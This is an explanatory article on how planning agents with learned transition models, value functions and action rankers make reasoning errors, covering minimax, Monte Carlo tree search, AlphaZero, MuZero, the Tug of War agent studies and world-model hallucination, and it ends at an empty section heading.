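# Kinds of reasoning error in planning agents with inaccurate learned models and value functions

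## How a planning agent chooses an action, and which parts are learned

A planning agent is a computer program that chooses each action by predicting what each available action would lead to, scoring the situations at the end of that lookahead, and taking the action with the best prospects. Alan Turing proposed this design for chess in 1952, as Plaat recounts in *Learning to Play* (2020), a textbook on game-playing programs. Deep Blue still used it when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programmers wrote the rules and most of the scoring for such systems by hand. In many later systems, a neural network learns from experience to produce the scores, and sometimes the predictions too.

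An agent's learned predictions and scores can be wrong in different ways. The agent may plan around a situation that could never arise, misjudge a situation it predicted correctly, or overlook the opponent's best reply. Any of these errors can lead to the same bad move, so fixing the agent requires finding out which error caused the move.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a position on a chessboard. An *action* is a choice open to the agent in that state, and it leads to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action. In board games it is usually 0 until the end, then +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A *policy* is a rule that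 gives, for every state, either one action or a probability for each possible action.

The *value* of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. It depends on how play continues, and so on the policy. The Bellman equation, which Plaat gives in this form, ties the value of a state *s* to the values of the states that may follow it:

$$V(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \, V(s')$$

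Here π(s) is the action the policy picks, R is the reward for it, and P is the probability of each possible next state s′. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. In chess, γ is 1 and every move leads to exactly one position, so until the game ends, the value of a position equals the value of the position after the chosen move.

This equation is why lookahead works. An agent that cannot judge the present state directly can calculate its value from the values of later states, but a wrong probability P or a wrong value V(s′) then produces a wrong value for *s*.

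### One decision, step by step

A single decision runs through five steps.

1. The agent proposes actions for itself and, in a game, replies for its opponent. Where there are too many to examine, an *action ranker* scores them before the search and so decides which ones the search examines.
2. A *transition model* predicts the next state from a state and the actions taken in it. Repeating the first two steps from each predicted state builds a tree, with the present state at its root.
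3. At some depth prediction stops. The states at that edge are the *leaves*, and a *value function* (also called an evaluation function) gives each of them a score.
4. A *backup* rule turns the leaf scores into scores for earlier states and actions, level by level, until every action at the root has one.
5. The agent takes the action with the best score, and at its next decision it builds a new tree.

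The backup rule is normally ordinary code, but an agent can learn any or all of the ranker, the transition model and the value function. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that learns all three to play a strategy game called Tug of War.

### Minimax search

Minimax is the classic backup rule for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A state takes the highest value among its successors when the agent is to move, and the lowest when the opponent is to move, on the assumption that the opponent also plays to win.

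A small tree can show how the rule works and, later, how it goes wrong. The agent has two actions, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The game involves some luck, and each number is the agent's true chance of winning from the resulting state.

| Agent's action | Opponent's reply | Value of the resulting state | Minimax value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | 0.7 | |
| A | a2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
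| B | b1 | 0.9 | |
| B | b2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the agent chooses A, the opponent picks a2 and the agent gets 0.6. If it chooses B, the opponent picks b2 and the agent gets 0.3. The right action is therefore A. B can lead to the best outcome in the tree, 0.9, but only if the opponent overlooks b2.

Real trees are much larger. If every state has *w* actions and the search looks *d* moves ahead, the tree has w^d leaves. Chess has roughly 10^47 possible states, so a program can't search to the end of the game from an ordinary position. It has to stop early and rely on the value function.

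Programs also save work by skipping branches, through either alpha-beta pruning or forward pruning. Alpha-beta pruning skips a branch only when the scores found so far prove that it cannot change the answer. Suppose the search has found that A is worth 0.6 and then looks at b2 first. B can now be worth at most 0.3, so b1 needs no score. Plaat calculates that in a tree with a million leaves, this can cut the number scored to the order of a thousand. Forward pruning drops actions before the search has looked at them, based on a quick estimate, so it may discard the best action if that action looks poor at first. An action ranker that keeps only its top few candidates is doing forward pruning.

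### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax in its plain form searches every branch to the same depth. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 for the game of Go, grows its tree a little at a time and spends most of its effort where results look good. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of versions that use neural networks, divides each round of the search into four phases:

- **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows one action after another down the existing tree until it reaches a leaf.
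- **Expansion.** It adds one or more new states below that leaf.
- **Evaluation.** It estimates the value of what it has added.
- **Backpropagation.** It carries the estimate back up the path and updates the record of every state along the way.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) lists three methods for the evaluation phase: a handcrafted formula, a learned estimator such as a neural network, and random playouts. A playout, or *rollout*, is a simulated continuation from the leaf, usually to the end of the game, with quick and often random moves. The leaf's value is the average result of several rollouts. Rollouts were the original evaluation method, and they let Go programs work without a value function when nobody had managed to write a good one.

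Selection has to balance two aims. The search should return to actions that have done well, and it should also try actions about which it has little information. The most common rule is UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. In each state *s* it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

$$\frac{W(s,a)}{N(s,a)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

W(s,a) is the sum of the results that followed action *a* in state *s*, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried that action there, and N(s) is the number of times it has visited the state. The first term is the average result so far. The second is a bonus that is larger for actions the search has tried less often. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. In states where the opponent moves, the search scores results from the opponent's point of view.

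The backup is an average. If a state has a mean score Q after *n* visits and a new result R comes in, its new mean is

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{nQ + R}{n + 1}$$

The replies to B show how selection and averaging work together. Take c = 1 and suppose that every visit to a reply returns its true value. For the opponent, b1 is worth 0.1 and b2 is worth 0.7. After one visit to b1 and two to b2, the formula gives b1 a score of 0.1 + √(ln 3 / 1), or about 1.15, and b2 a score of 0.7 + √(ln 3 / 2), or about 1.44, so the search visits b2 again. After five visits, four of them to b2, b1's bonus has grown enough to put it slightly ahead, 1.37 to 1.33, and the search visits b1 a second time. After ten visits, two to b1 and eight to b2, B's average value for the agent is 0.42. The same procedure gives A an average of 0.64.

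So the averages come to favor the same action as minimax, though their values differ from minimax's. B's average was 0.6 after one visit to each reply, and it falls toward 0.3 as the search visits the opponent's better reply more often. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT settles on the best action given enough visits, but Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a later result that, in the worst case, the time this takes can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. Practical searches typically stop after one thousand to ten thousand rounds. The agent then plays the action with the most visits or, in some versions, the best average.

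### AlphaZero: known rules, learned judgement

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero starts with the exact rules of chess, shogi and Go and learns everything else by playing against itself. During search, it uses the rules to generate the position that follows each move, detect the end of a game, and score a finished game. Its transition model is therefore perfect, so its search tree contains no mispredicted positions.

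The learned part is one network with two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The number *v* estimates the expected result from position *s* and replaces rollouts. The vector *p* gives each move a probability and acts as the action ranker. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes it as an extra exploration bonus for the most promising moves. It steers the search without deleting moves, so a legal move with a very low probability stays in the tree but may get hardly any visits.

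Both outputs learn from self-play. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move and then adjusted the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}$$

plus a penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the actual result of the game, and π is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The first term pulls the value estimate toward real results. The second pulls the move probabilities toward the choices that the search made, so the ranker learns to imitate the search that it guides.

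AlphaZero relies heavily on its learned estimates. It examined about 80 thousand chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then a champion chess program with a handcrafted evaluation function. AlphaZero won their 100-game match without losing a game.

### MuZero: a learned model as well

Exact rules are rarely available outside board games. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learns its own substitute for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

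- The representation function *h* turns past observations, such as board positions or screen images, into an internal state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function *g* takes an internal state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function *f* returns move probabilities and a value for an internal state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

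The dynamics function is the transition model. It is trained together with the other two functions, over sequences of five steps, to predict rewards, values and move probabilities. Unlike an ordinary transition model, it is not trained to reproduce the board or the screen, so its internal states may take any form that helps with those predictions. A transition model of this sort, with rewards and values as its targets, is called a *value-equivalent model*. Its states can't be compared with the true position to check whether a piece is on the wrong square.

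| Part of the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | Rules of the game | Learned |
| Which actions are legal | Rules, everywhere in the tree | Rules at the root; learned below it |
| End of the game inside the tree | Rules | No special treatment; learned values |
| Rewards and final results inside the tree | Rules | Learned |
| Ranking of actions | Learned | Learned |
| Value of a leaf | Learned | Learned |
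| Selection and backup | Fixed formulas | Fixed formulas |

Each additional part marked "learned" in the right-hand column can introduce its own errors. For example, MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, so it depends on how well the network learned in training to treat a finished game as a state that never changes. In the backup, MuZero adds the discounted predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value of the leaf, so an error in a predicted reward makes the total wrong, as an error in the value does.

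Using a learned model did little to weaken MuZero's play in board games. It matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, where its play kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. On Atari video games, the gains from search levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues presumed that the difference arose because the model was less accurate in Atari, but they did not test this separately.

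### Four faults, one wrong action

In the correct version of the small tree above, A is worth 0.6, B is worth 0.3, and the agent plays A. Each row below introduces one error involving the reply b2 and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

| Faulty part | What happens at b2 | Value of A | Value of B | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right state, right score of 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | A |
| Transition model | Predicts a different state, one that really would be worth 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |
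| Value function | Right state, but a score of 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |
| Action ranker | Drops b2 before the search | 0.6 | 0.9 | B |
| Rollouts | Right state, but the simulated games from it average 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |

In all four cases the agent chooses a position worth 0.3 over one worth 0.6. Averaging over the replies does not prevent this error. With equal visits to every reply, A averages 0.65 and B averages 0.6 in the correct tree, but the faults raise B to 0.85 or 0.9.

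Three of the four faults produce the same numbers at the root. The missing reply gives 0.9 where the others give 0.8, but 0.9 doesn't identify that fault, because a value function that scored b2 at 0.95 would also leave B at 0.9. To tell the causes apart, one has to look inside the tree. In the first case, the value function's score of 0.8 is correct for the state it received, so training it further would not help. In the third case, every prediction and score in the tree is correct, and the fault is that something is missing.

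AlphaZero cannot have the first of these faults because it plans with the exact rules of the game. AlphaZero, MuZero and the Tug of War agent do not use rollouts, so none of them can have the rollout fault. The Tug of War agent can have the other three.

### Flaws, bad actions and the limits of search

A *reasoning flaw* is a wrong inference at one step of the search, whether or not it changes the chosen action. If the value function scores b2 at 0.5, it is wrong by 0.2, but B's minimax value is then 0.5 and the agent still plays A. Wrongly scoring a1 at 0.95 would not change the action either, because the opponent would choose a2. Lam and colleagues found that, in practice too, errors in their agent's trees did not necessarily show in the action it chose.

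A good record of results is weak evidence of sound reasoning, because a flaw that is harmless in one position can change the agent's move in another where the alternatives are closer in value. For this reason, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond Value* that testers should judge an agent by its individual inferences as well as its total reward. Their method requires states that people can read, so it can't be applied to MuZero.

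That method also assumes that the planner itself is sound, as minimax is, so any mistake must come from a learned part. The 2021 study of the Tug of War agent includes a stronger claim, that the agent would play perfectly if its learned components were perfect. This is true for minimax but nearly trivial, because with exact predictions and exact values a one-step search would be enough. Search depth starts to matter when the value function is imperfect. A leaf may get a bad score that two more moves of search would have corrected, in which case the error comes from both the value function and the depth limit.

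Monte Carlo tree search weakens the assumption further. Suppose the search runs out of time after one visit each to a1, a2 and b1. Its averages are 0.65 for A and 0.9 for B, so the agent plays B even though every learned part was right. A longer search would reach b2. The tree would look the same if the action ranker had discarded b2, but then no amount of extra search would reach it. More search can also make the choice worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this can happen to UCT in certain artificial games, even with perfect scores.

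## The flaws two studies found in one agent's search trees

The Tug of War agent is a good subject for tracing errors to their source because it has three learned parts and states that people can read. A group at Oregon State University built the game and the agent, then searched the agent's trees for reasoning flaws in two studies. In the first, from 2021, people who had built the system read the trees on a screen. For the second, which Lam and colleagues published in June 2022, the group wrote rules that a computer could check against every state in a tree.

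### The game

Tug of War runs on the engine of StarCraft 2, a commercial strategy game. Two players face each other across a map with two lanes, and each has one base in each lane. A wave begins every 30 seconds. Before each wave, a player picks one lane and buys buildings there. Each building then produces one soldier, or *unit*, per wave. The units walk toward the enemy's base on their own, fight any enemy units they meet and attack the base if they reach it.

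There are three types of unit. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. Players can rarely afford everything they want. According to *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022), a related study by the same group, a player starts with 150 minerals (the game's money) and receives 100 more each round. A pylon, an economic building, adds 75 per round, and a player may own up to three.

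Each base starts with 2,000 health points, and a player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If all four bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest one loses.

Four rules of the game make certain predictions impossible:

- A base never regains health.
- Units come only from buildings of their own type.
- Purchases and fights in one lane have no effect on the other lane.
- The game ends as soon as a base falls.

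The damage in a fight also varies at random, and a player cannot see how much money the opponent has saved. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) point out that a player could work out the opponent's savings from known incomes and prices, though a human would struggle to do so quickly.

### The agent

Just before each wave, the agent receives the state of the game as a list of numbers. The list includes the wave number, the health of the four bases, the agent's own money, both players' buildings and pylons, and the number of units of each type in each quarter of each lane. It omits the health of individual units.

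The action ranker and the value function come from a single neural network, a *Q-function*. For a state *s* and an action *a*, Q(s,a) estimates the agent's chance of winning if it takes that action. The ranker sorts actions by this number. The value function gives a state the number of its best action:

$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

One learning error in the network can both remove a good action from the search and give a leaf the wrong score. The network estimates the probability of each way a game can end, such as a win by destroying the enemy's top base. The agent's estimated chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of the endings in which it wins. The network learned by playing for two days against a pool of previously trained agents.

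The transition model is a separate network trained on recorded games. Given a state and both players' purchases, it predicts what the state will be 30 seconds later. It is deterministic, so it always makes the same prediction for the same input, although a real fight can end in several ways. Lam and colleagues judged this good enough for strong play.

The search looks two moves ahead, or one minute of game time. At the root it keeps the agent's 20 highest-ranked actions and the enemy's 10, which makes 200 combinations, each leading to a predicted state. From each state it keeps 5 actions for the agent and 3 for the enemy, which gives 3,000 leaves. Minimax then carries the leaf scores back to the root. A player may have tens of thousands of possible purchases, so the 20 kept at the root can be a very small share of them.

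The agent played well despite these shortcuts. It won 80% to 90% of its games against agents that act without searching.

### What five insiders found in lost games

The participants in the 2021 study were three of the system's main software developers and two designers of the agent's architecture and learning method. They worked together for about four hours over several sessions. They started with 13 games the agent had lost, because reasoning errors had probably contributed to those losses.

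The team learned little from early decisions, because almost every action had the same predicted chance of winning. It turned to decisions just before that chance dropped suddenly, and to decisions where the chance varied sharply between actions. This is an efficient way to find flaws, but it can't show how common they are, because the team chose decisions where it expected flaws and examined no wins for comparison.

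In one tree, a predicted state showed the agent's bottom base with almost no health after heavy damage. In the predicted state for 30 seconds later, the base had more health than before. The team suggested that the transition model had been trained on too few such situations, because the agent won so often late in training that its bases were rarely close to destruction.

A second error was that the model had learned to let purchases in one lane affect its predictions for the other. The team compared its predictions for two actions in which both players bought only in the top lane. The bottom lane should have looked the same in both, but the number of marines there differed. The randomness of real fights can't explain the difference, because the model is deterministic.

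In another tree, the enemy had two immortals in the bottom lane but no building that could produce them. This is a *hallucinated state*, meaning a predicted state that cannot follow from the present one or cannot exist at all. The agent rarely used immortals in that lane, so the team guessed that the model had not learned the link between the unit and its building.

Lam and colleagues attributed these three errors to the transition model and two others to the value function. In the first value function error, the transition model predicted that the agent's bottom base would have about zero health at decision point 26, which means defeat. The search still predicted a state for decision point 27, and the value function gave that state a nonzero chance of winning. Minimax carried this score back to the root, so a line of play that ended in defeat ranked above an arguably better one.

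The researchers added that this flaw might lie in the procedure that builds the tree, which should have treated the health as zero and stopped. That explanation is at least as convincing as their first one, because a simple check in the search code would have prevented the error without retraining. The search could not have detected the defeat from the transition model's predicted reward, because the training data recorded a reward of zero both for a loss and for every state of an unfinished game.

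The last flaw was a pair of nearly identical action sequences that led to nearly identical leaves. For one leaf, the value function forecast that the agent would probably win by destroying the enemy's top base, and for the other, by destroying the bottom base. The forecasts disagree only about how the agent would win, and minimax uses the total chance of winning, so the agent might have chosen the same action with either forecast. A small difference can also decide which of two weakened bases falls first, so this is less certain to be a flaw than the others, which all break a rule of the game.

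The team then wrote a script to search every tree from six lost games for predicted increases in base health. In four of those games, the agent had predicted an increase at the decision point before the moment preceding defeat. Some of the predicted increases exceeded 10%.

This does not show that the error caused the losses. A tree contains thousands of predictions, and a single bad one is enough for a match. The team did not report how often the script found matches in games the agent won. The later study found predicted rises in the enemy's base health at almost every decision point of one game, so finding one shortly before a defeat may be weak evidence of what caused it.

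### From individual flaws to rules

Most of the flaws found in the 2021 study had short, general descriptions. In the 2022 study, Lam and colleagues built on this by adapting CheckList, a method for testing language software. They stored the agent's search trees in a database and wrote each test as a query that returns every state or prediction with a given fault. The queries fall into three classes.

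A *static state rule* examines one predicted state and its forecast. One such rule finds states with immortals in the top lane but no immortal building there. Another finds states in which the agent's top base has zero health but the agent's predicted chance of winning is above zero.

A *transition rule* compares a state with the state predicted to follow it. The check for rising base health belongs here.

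A *symmetry rule* tests whether a change to the input produces the corresponding change in the output. For example, swapping the two lanes in the input should swap them in the prediction, and swapping the players' sides should swap the predicted armies. Checking these rules requires extra runs of the networks on states that never occurred in the recorded game.

The developers applied some of the rules to one lost game with 29 decision points. They reported these counts:

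| Fault in the prediction | Rule class | Violations | When they occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy's top base gains more than 5 health points | Transition | 26,540 | Almost every decision point, but not the first two |
| Agent's top base gains health | Transition | 2,403 | Five decision points |
| Enemy's bottom base loses health though the agent has no buildings in that lane | Transition | 6,311 | The first five decision points |
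| Agent has immortals but no building for them | Static state | 663 | Three decision points, with 611 cases at the last one |
| Agent has banelings but no building for them | Static state | 2 | Decision point 2 |

The two rows on units without buildings support the explanation that the flaws come from scarce training data. Banelings are cheaper than immortals and the agent bought them more often, so the model had more chances to learn where they come from.

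The same explanation works less well for base health. The developers noticed that violations were most frequent when the agent's own base was low on health, and they again recommended more training on such states. But the enemy's top base had eleven times as many violations as the agent's. An agent that usually wins should have seen plenty of damaged enemy bases in training, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the whole cause. Neither study included retraining the agent to test this explanation.

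The study reports the 26,540 violations as about a quarter of 103,520 predicted transitions, but that denominator is doubtful. The paper also reports that the largest tree had 1,227 transitions and 3,680 states. Even if all 29 trees were that large, they would hold only 35,583 transitions, though they could hold 103,520 states. The flaw was clearly common, but its exact rate is uncertain.

The counts also don't show how serious the errors were. An example in the study's interface flags a base whose predicted health rises from 1,991 to 1,994, a change of 0.15% of full health. The rule behind the 26,540 cases excludes rises of 5 points or less, but it counts a rise of 6 points the same as a rise of 600.

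Tests of this kind have since spread to *world models*, transition models that often generate video of what a robot or vehicle would see next. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) describes a class of automated tests that measure violations of known constraints, including quantities that may change in only one direction. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, grade each violation instead of only counting it. For a predicted video *v* and *K* physical rules, their score is

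$$PA(v) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_k(v)$$

where δₖ is 0 if the prediction obeys rule *k* and 1 if it breaks the rule severely. A similar scale for Tug of War would separate a rounding error from a base that recovers half its health.

### What seven students thought to check

The developers already knew their agent's weak points, so Lam and colleagues also tested whether others could use the method. They recruited seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course but had never seen the game or the agent. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing as many rules as they could.

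They wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged 98 of them *sound*, meaning that any violation is certainly a flaw. Another 12 were *suspicion* rules, which describe what usually happens, so a violation is worth checking but may not be a flaw. The remaining 16, about one in eight, were *unsound* because they rested on a misunderstanding of the game, and they would have raised false alarms.

Two of the researchers sorted the 110 sound and suspicion rules into four categories according to the constraint that a violation would break:

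| Category | What the rules check | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | One thing changes or exists only if another does, such as units and their buildings | 61 |
| Symmetry | Mirrored inputs give mirrored outputs | 22 |
| Value out of range | A number stays within its limits, such as base health between 0 and 2,000 | 20 |
| Monotonicity | A number moves only in the permitted direction, such as falling base health | 7 |

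The largest subgroup, with 26 causal rules, dealt with wins or losses that the agent should not have predicted. Another 19 dealt with units that had no building. About two-thirds of the 110 rules were original, not variations on examples from the tutorial or on flaws the students had seen in sample trees.

These numbers reflect what people thought to test, so they are a poor guide to how often the agent makes each error. Monotonicity has the fewest rules, yet one monotonicity rule produced the highest count in the developers' test. The totals also depend heavily on individual students. One wrote 41 of the 110 rules, many of them slight variations of one another. Another wrote 13 but covered ten of the fifteen subgroups.

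### Sorting by component and sorting by constraint

The 2021 study sorts flaws by the part of the agent that produced them, while the 2022 study sorts rules by the comparison they make and the constraint they check. The table below classifies the five flaws from 2021 under both schemes. The 2022 study itself classifies rising health, units without buildings and the win after a loss. The other entries follow from its definitions.

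| Flaw | Component (2021) | Rule class (2022) | Constraint (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base gains health | Transition model | Transition | Monotonicity |
| A lane changes though nobody bought anything there | Transition model | None | Causal |
| Units exist without a building | Transition model | Static state | Causal |
| The agent may still win after losing | Value function, or tree construction | Static state | Causal |
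| Similar leaves receive opposite forecasts | Value function | None | None |

Two of the flaws fit none of the three rule classes because finding them requires comparing two branches of the tree. Rules in the existing classes check a single state, a state and its successor, or a state and its mirror image. A fourth class that compares neighboring branches would cover both flaws, although the last flaw would yield only suspicion rules.

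The table also shows that errors in different components can break the same kind of constraint. Units without a building and a win after a loss both break causal constraints, but the first error is in a predicted state and the second is in a score. Of the students' 110 rules, 69 test predicted states and 41 test forecasts of who will win. People need to know the constraint to find more cases of a flaw and the component to repair the agent.

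Even people who know the system can find it difficult to assign an error to a component. Khanna and colleagues used ten errors from the same kind of agent in their own study and labelled each with a component. They attributed an immortal without a building to the value function, and a forecast of victory after certain defeat to the transition model. The 2021 study labelled these two errors the other way round. Khanna and colleagues may have swapped the labels by accident, since exchanging the two would leave their totals unchanged.

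The studies disagree in a similar way about the last row of the table. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021) describe two actions that differed by a single marine but had predicted chances of winning of 98.7% and 0.5%. In their worked example, they attribute the gap to the transition model reacting too strongly to the extra marine. The 2021 case study attributed the gap in its own pair to the value function, because the leaves looked alike. Both diagnoses could be right. The transition model is the likely source if a small change in the action produces very different leaves, and the value function is the likely source if similar leaves get very different scores. Replacing one component at a time with a correct one would give stronger evidence.

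### Errors that these methods miss

Neither study reports a flaw in the action ranker, but such a flaw would have been hard to find with either study's methods. When the ranker discards a good action, the tree contains no resulting state for a person to inspect or a query to check. Khanna and colleagues note that parts of the search space were unavailable even to them for this reason.

The planner can also cause errors. Both players buy before a wave begins, and neither sees the other's purchase until the wave has started. In minimax search, however, the simulated enemy chooses after seeing what the agent bought. Because each type of unit beats one other type, the enemy gains a substantial advantage, and an action may look worse than it is even if every learned part is correct. This weakens the 2022 study's assumption that the planner is sound.

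The rules also catch only predictions that conflict with something the tester knows about the game, so a forecast that is possible but wrong passes every test. In a lost game that Tabatabai and colleagues examined, the enemy bought nine marines where the agent had predicted a single immortal. At the next decision, the agent still predicted a 98% to 99% chance of winning for most of its actions, although its bottom base was about to collapse. The tests would miss both errors because the game's rules don't exclude either prediction.

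People miss errors too, even visible ones. Khanna and colleagues asked 65 strategy-game players with no AI training to find the ten errors in their study. The researchers had exaggerated most of the errors because testers rarely noticed the originals. Participants who followed a structured review process still found only 23% on average, and the others found 8%. All participants had limited time and no definition of an error, so experts given more time and a definition might do better.

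The 2022 method could not be applied to MuZero because MuZero's internal states are unreadable. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) has made this less of an obstacle by reconstructing observations from those states in two board games and three Atari games. A rule could be applied to the reconstructions, but a violation might come from the reconstruction rather than from MuZero's transition model.

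The studies also don't show how many of the flaws changed a move, because neither corrected a flaw and repeated the search. *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a similar test for a different planner, which checks its own predicted transitions and discards those that seem invalid. On a set of robot manipulation tasks, the planner succeeded 63% of the time with the check and 25% without it, using the same amount of search. There is no such test for Tug of War, so it is unknown how many bad moves or lost games the 26,540 violations caused.

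## Errors in the predicted next state

In the example tree, a wrong prediction of the state after the opponent's reply b2 made the agent choose B over the better action A. Several faults in a transition model can produce such a prediction, and they need different repairs.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) defines a wrong prediction by what the environment allows. Let R(s) be the set of states that could follow state *s* under any action, and let R(s,a) be the subset that could follow action *a*. A predicted state outside R(s) is impossible under any action, such as one in which a wall has dissolved or an object has appeared from nowhere. If the predicted state is in R(s) but outside R(s,a), it is possible, but only after a different action.

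Suppose the model always predicts the state after b1, even when the opponent replies with b2. B is then worth 0.9 in the tree, and the agent plays it. Checking the predicted state against the rules would not reveal the error, because the state after b1 is legal.

### Misread states and ignored actions

An agent that receives images must turn them into an internal state, and it can make its first mistake there. Hansen and Wang (2026) studied this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, using a world model with 350 million parameters that predicts video of simulated robots and arcade games. An encoder compresses each video frame into a list of numbers. A dynamics network predicts the next list from the earlier ones and the action, and a decoder turns the predicted list into a picture. The encoder and decoder form the *tokenizer*.

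To control what the model learned from, they built a dataset of 65,600 recorded episodes, or 427 hours of video, covering 210 tasks. They trained the model on 200 tasks and kept ten for later tests. They use "hallucination" for any plausible-looking output that departs from reality, and they distinguish three types:

- **Perceptual.** The tokenizer misrepresents the present scene before any prediction starts. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from training. The dynamics network then plans moves through the wrong maze. Encoding and decoding a single frame exposes this error, because no prediction is involved.
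- **Action-marginalized.** The predicted next state hardly depends on the action. To find such cases, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among examples. If this raises the prediction error by less than 10%, they count the action as ignored.
- **Scene-diverging.** The predicted video departs from what could physically happen, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point. They count a scene as divergent when the prediction is no closer to the real video than a copy of the last frame would be. This measure covers many steps, so it mixes single bad predictions with errors that accumulate.

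A model that ignores the action is especially harmful to a planner. If it predicts the same next state after every action, all the actions get the same value and the search has no basis for choosing among them.

Some models do not have this fault. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports a similar test of three models. The researchers reversed the actions but kept the real outcome fixed. Prediction error rose in all three models, so they did use the action. It also rose when only the color of an object changed, even though the simulated state was the same.

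### Actions that should fail but succeed in the model

A model can respond to actions in general and still predict success for an action that would fail. Yang and colleagues call this *optimism bias*. They altered successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. Many of the 12 model configurations they tested still produced videos of the robot succeeding, and larger models did not reliably follow actions better.

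Their explanation is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They describe the predicted probability of a video *v*, given the first image *o* and the action *a*, as a product of two factors:

$$p(v \mid o, a) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(v \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(v \mid o, a)$$

The first factor reflects what usually happens in such a scene, and the second reflects the action. Suppose the first favors success by 19 to 1 and the second, for a weak grip, favors failure by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 19 to 5, so the model still gives success a probability of 79%. More successful demonstrations would strengthen the first factor and make the error worse, while recordings of failures would reduce it.

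Language models make the same mistake in text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a *language world model* as a model that uses the history and the current action to predict the next observation as text, such as the output of a terminal command or the results of a web search.

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models in text simulators of a household (ALFWorld) and of school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Without examples, the language model Gemma-4-26B-A4B predicted the exact next observation 3.6% of the time in ALFWorld and 0.4% in ScienceWorld. Exact matching counts harmless differences in wording as errors, so these figures make the predictions look worse than they were. The paper's system, WorldEvolver, gives the model similar transitions from the agent's own experience, along with rules drawn from earlier mistakes.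 This raised exact matches to 52.9% in ALFWorld and 51.6% in ScienceWorld.

In two of the remaining errors, the retrieved examples were similar to the current case but lacked information needed to predict the result. In one, from ALFWorld, the proposed action was "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1". The model predicted that the agent would pick up the bottle, but the environment returned "Nothing happens." The retrieved examples included a successful pickup of another bottle and an observation of bottle 2 in the garbage can, but none showed the condition that blocked this pickup.

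In ScienceWorld, the proposed action was to connect a light bulb to a switch "using yellow wire". The model predicted a connection, but the environment returned "No known action matches that input." Three of the five retrieved examples were commands that had failed because they didn't name the exact contact points. The new command did name them, but it failed because of a different problem with its wording, which none of the retrieved examples showed.

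A false prediction of failure can be harder to detect than a false prediction of success. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) describes an agent that skips actions predicted to fail, takes those predicted to succeed, and checks the prediction for each action it takes. The agent therefore discovers a false prediction of success as soon as it takes the action, but it may never discover a false prediction of failure because it does not try the action.

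An agent's success rate can stay nearly the same when its predictions become much less accurate, possibly because the agent corrects its mistakes quickly. When Zhang and colleagues erased WorldEvolver's memory before each recorded ScienceWorld episode, the exact-match accuracy of its predictions fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. In a separate planning test, erasing the memory before each task lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point. The agent in that test saw the real result after every action, had five attempts at each task, and kept its memory between attempts.

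### Broken laws of the environment

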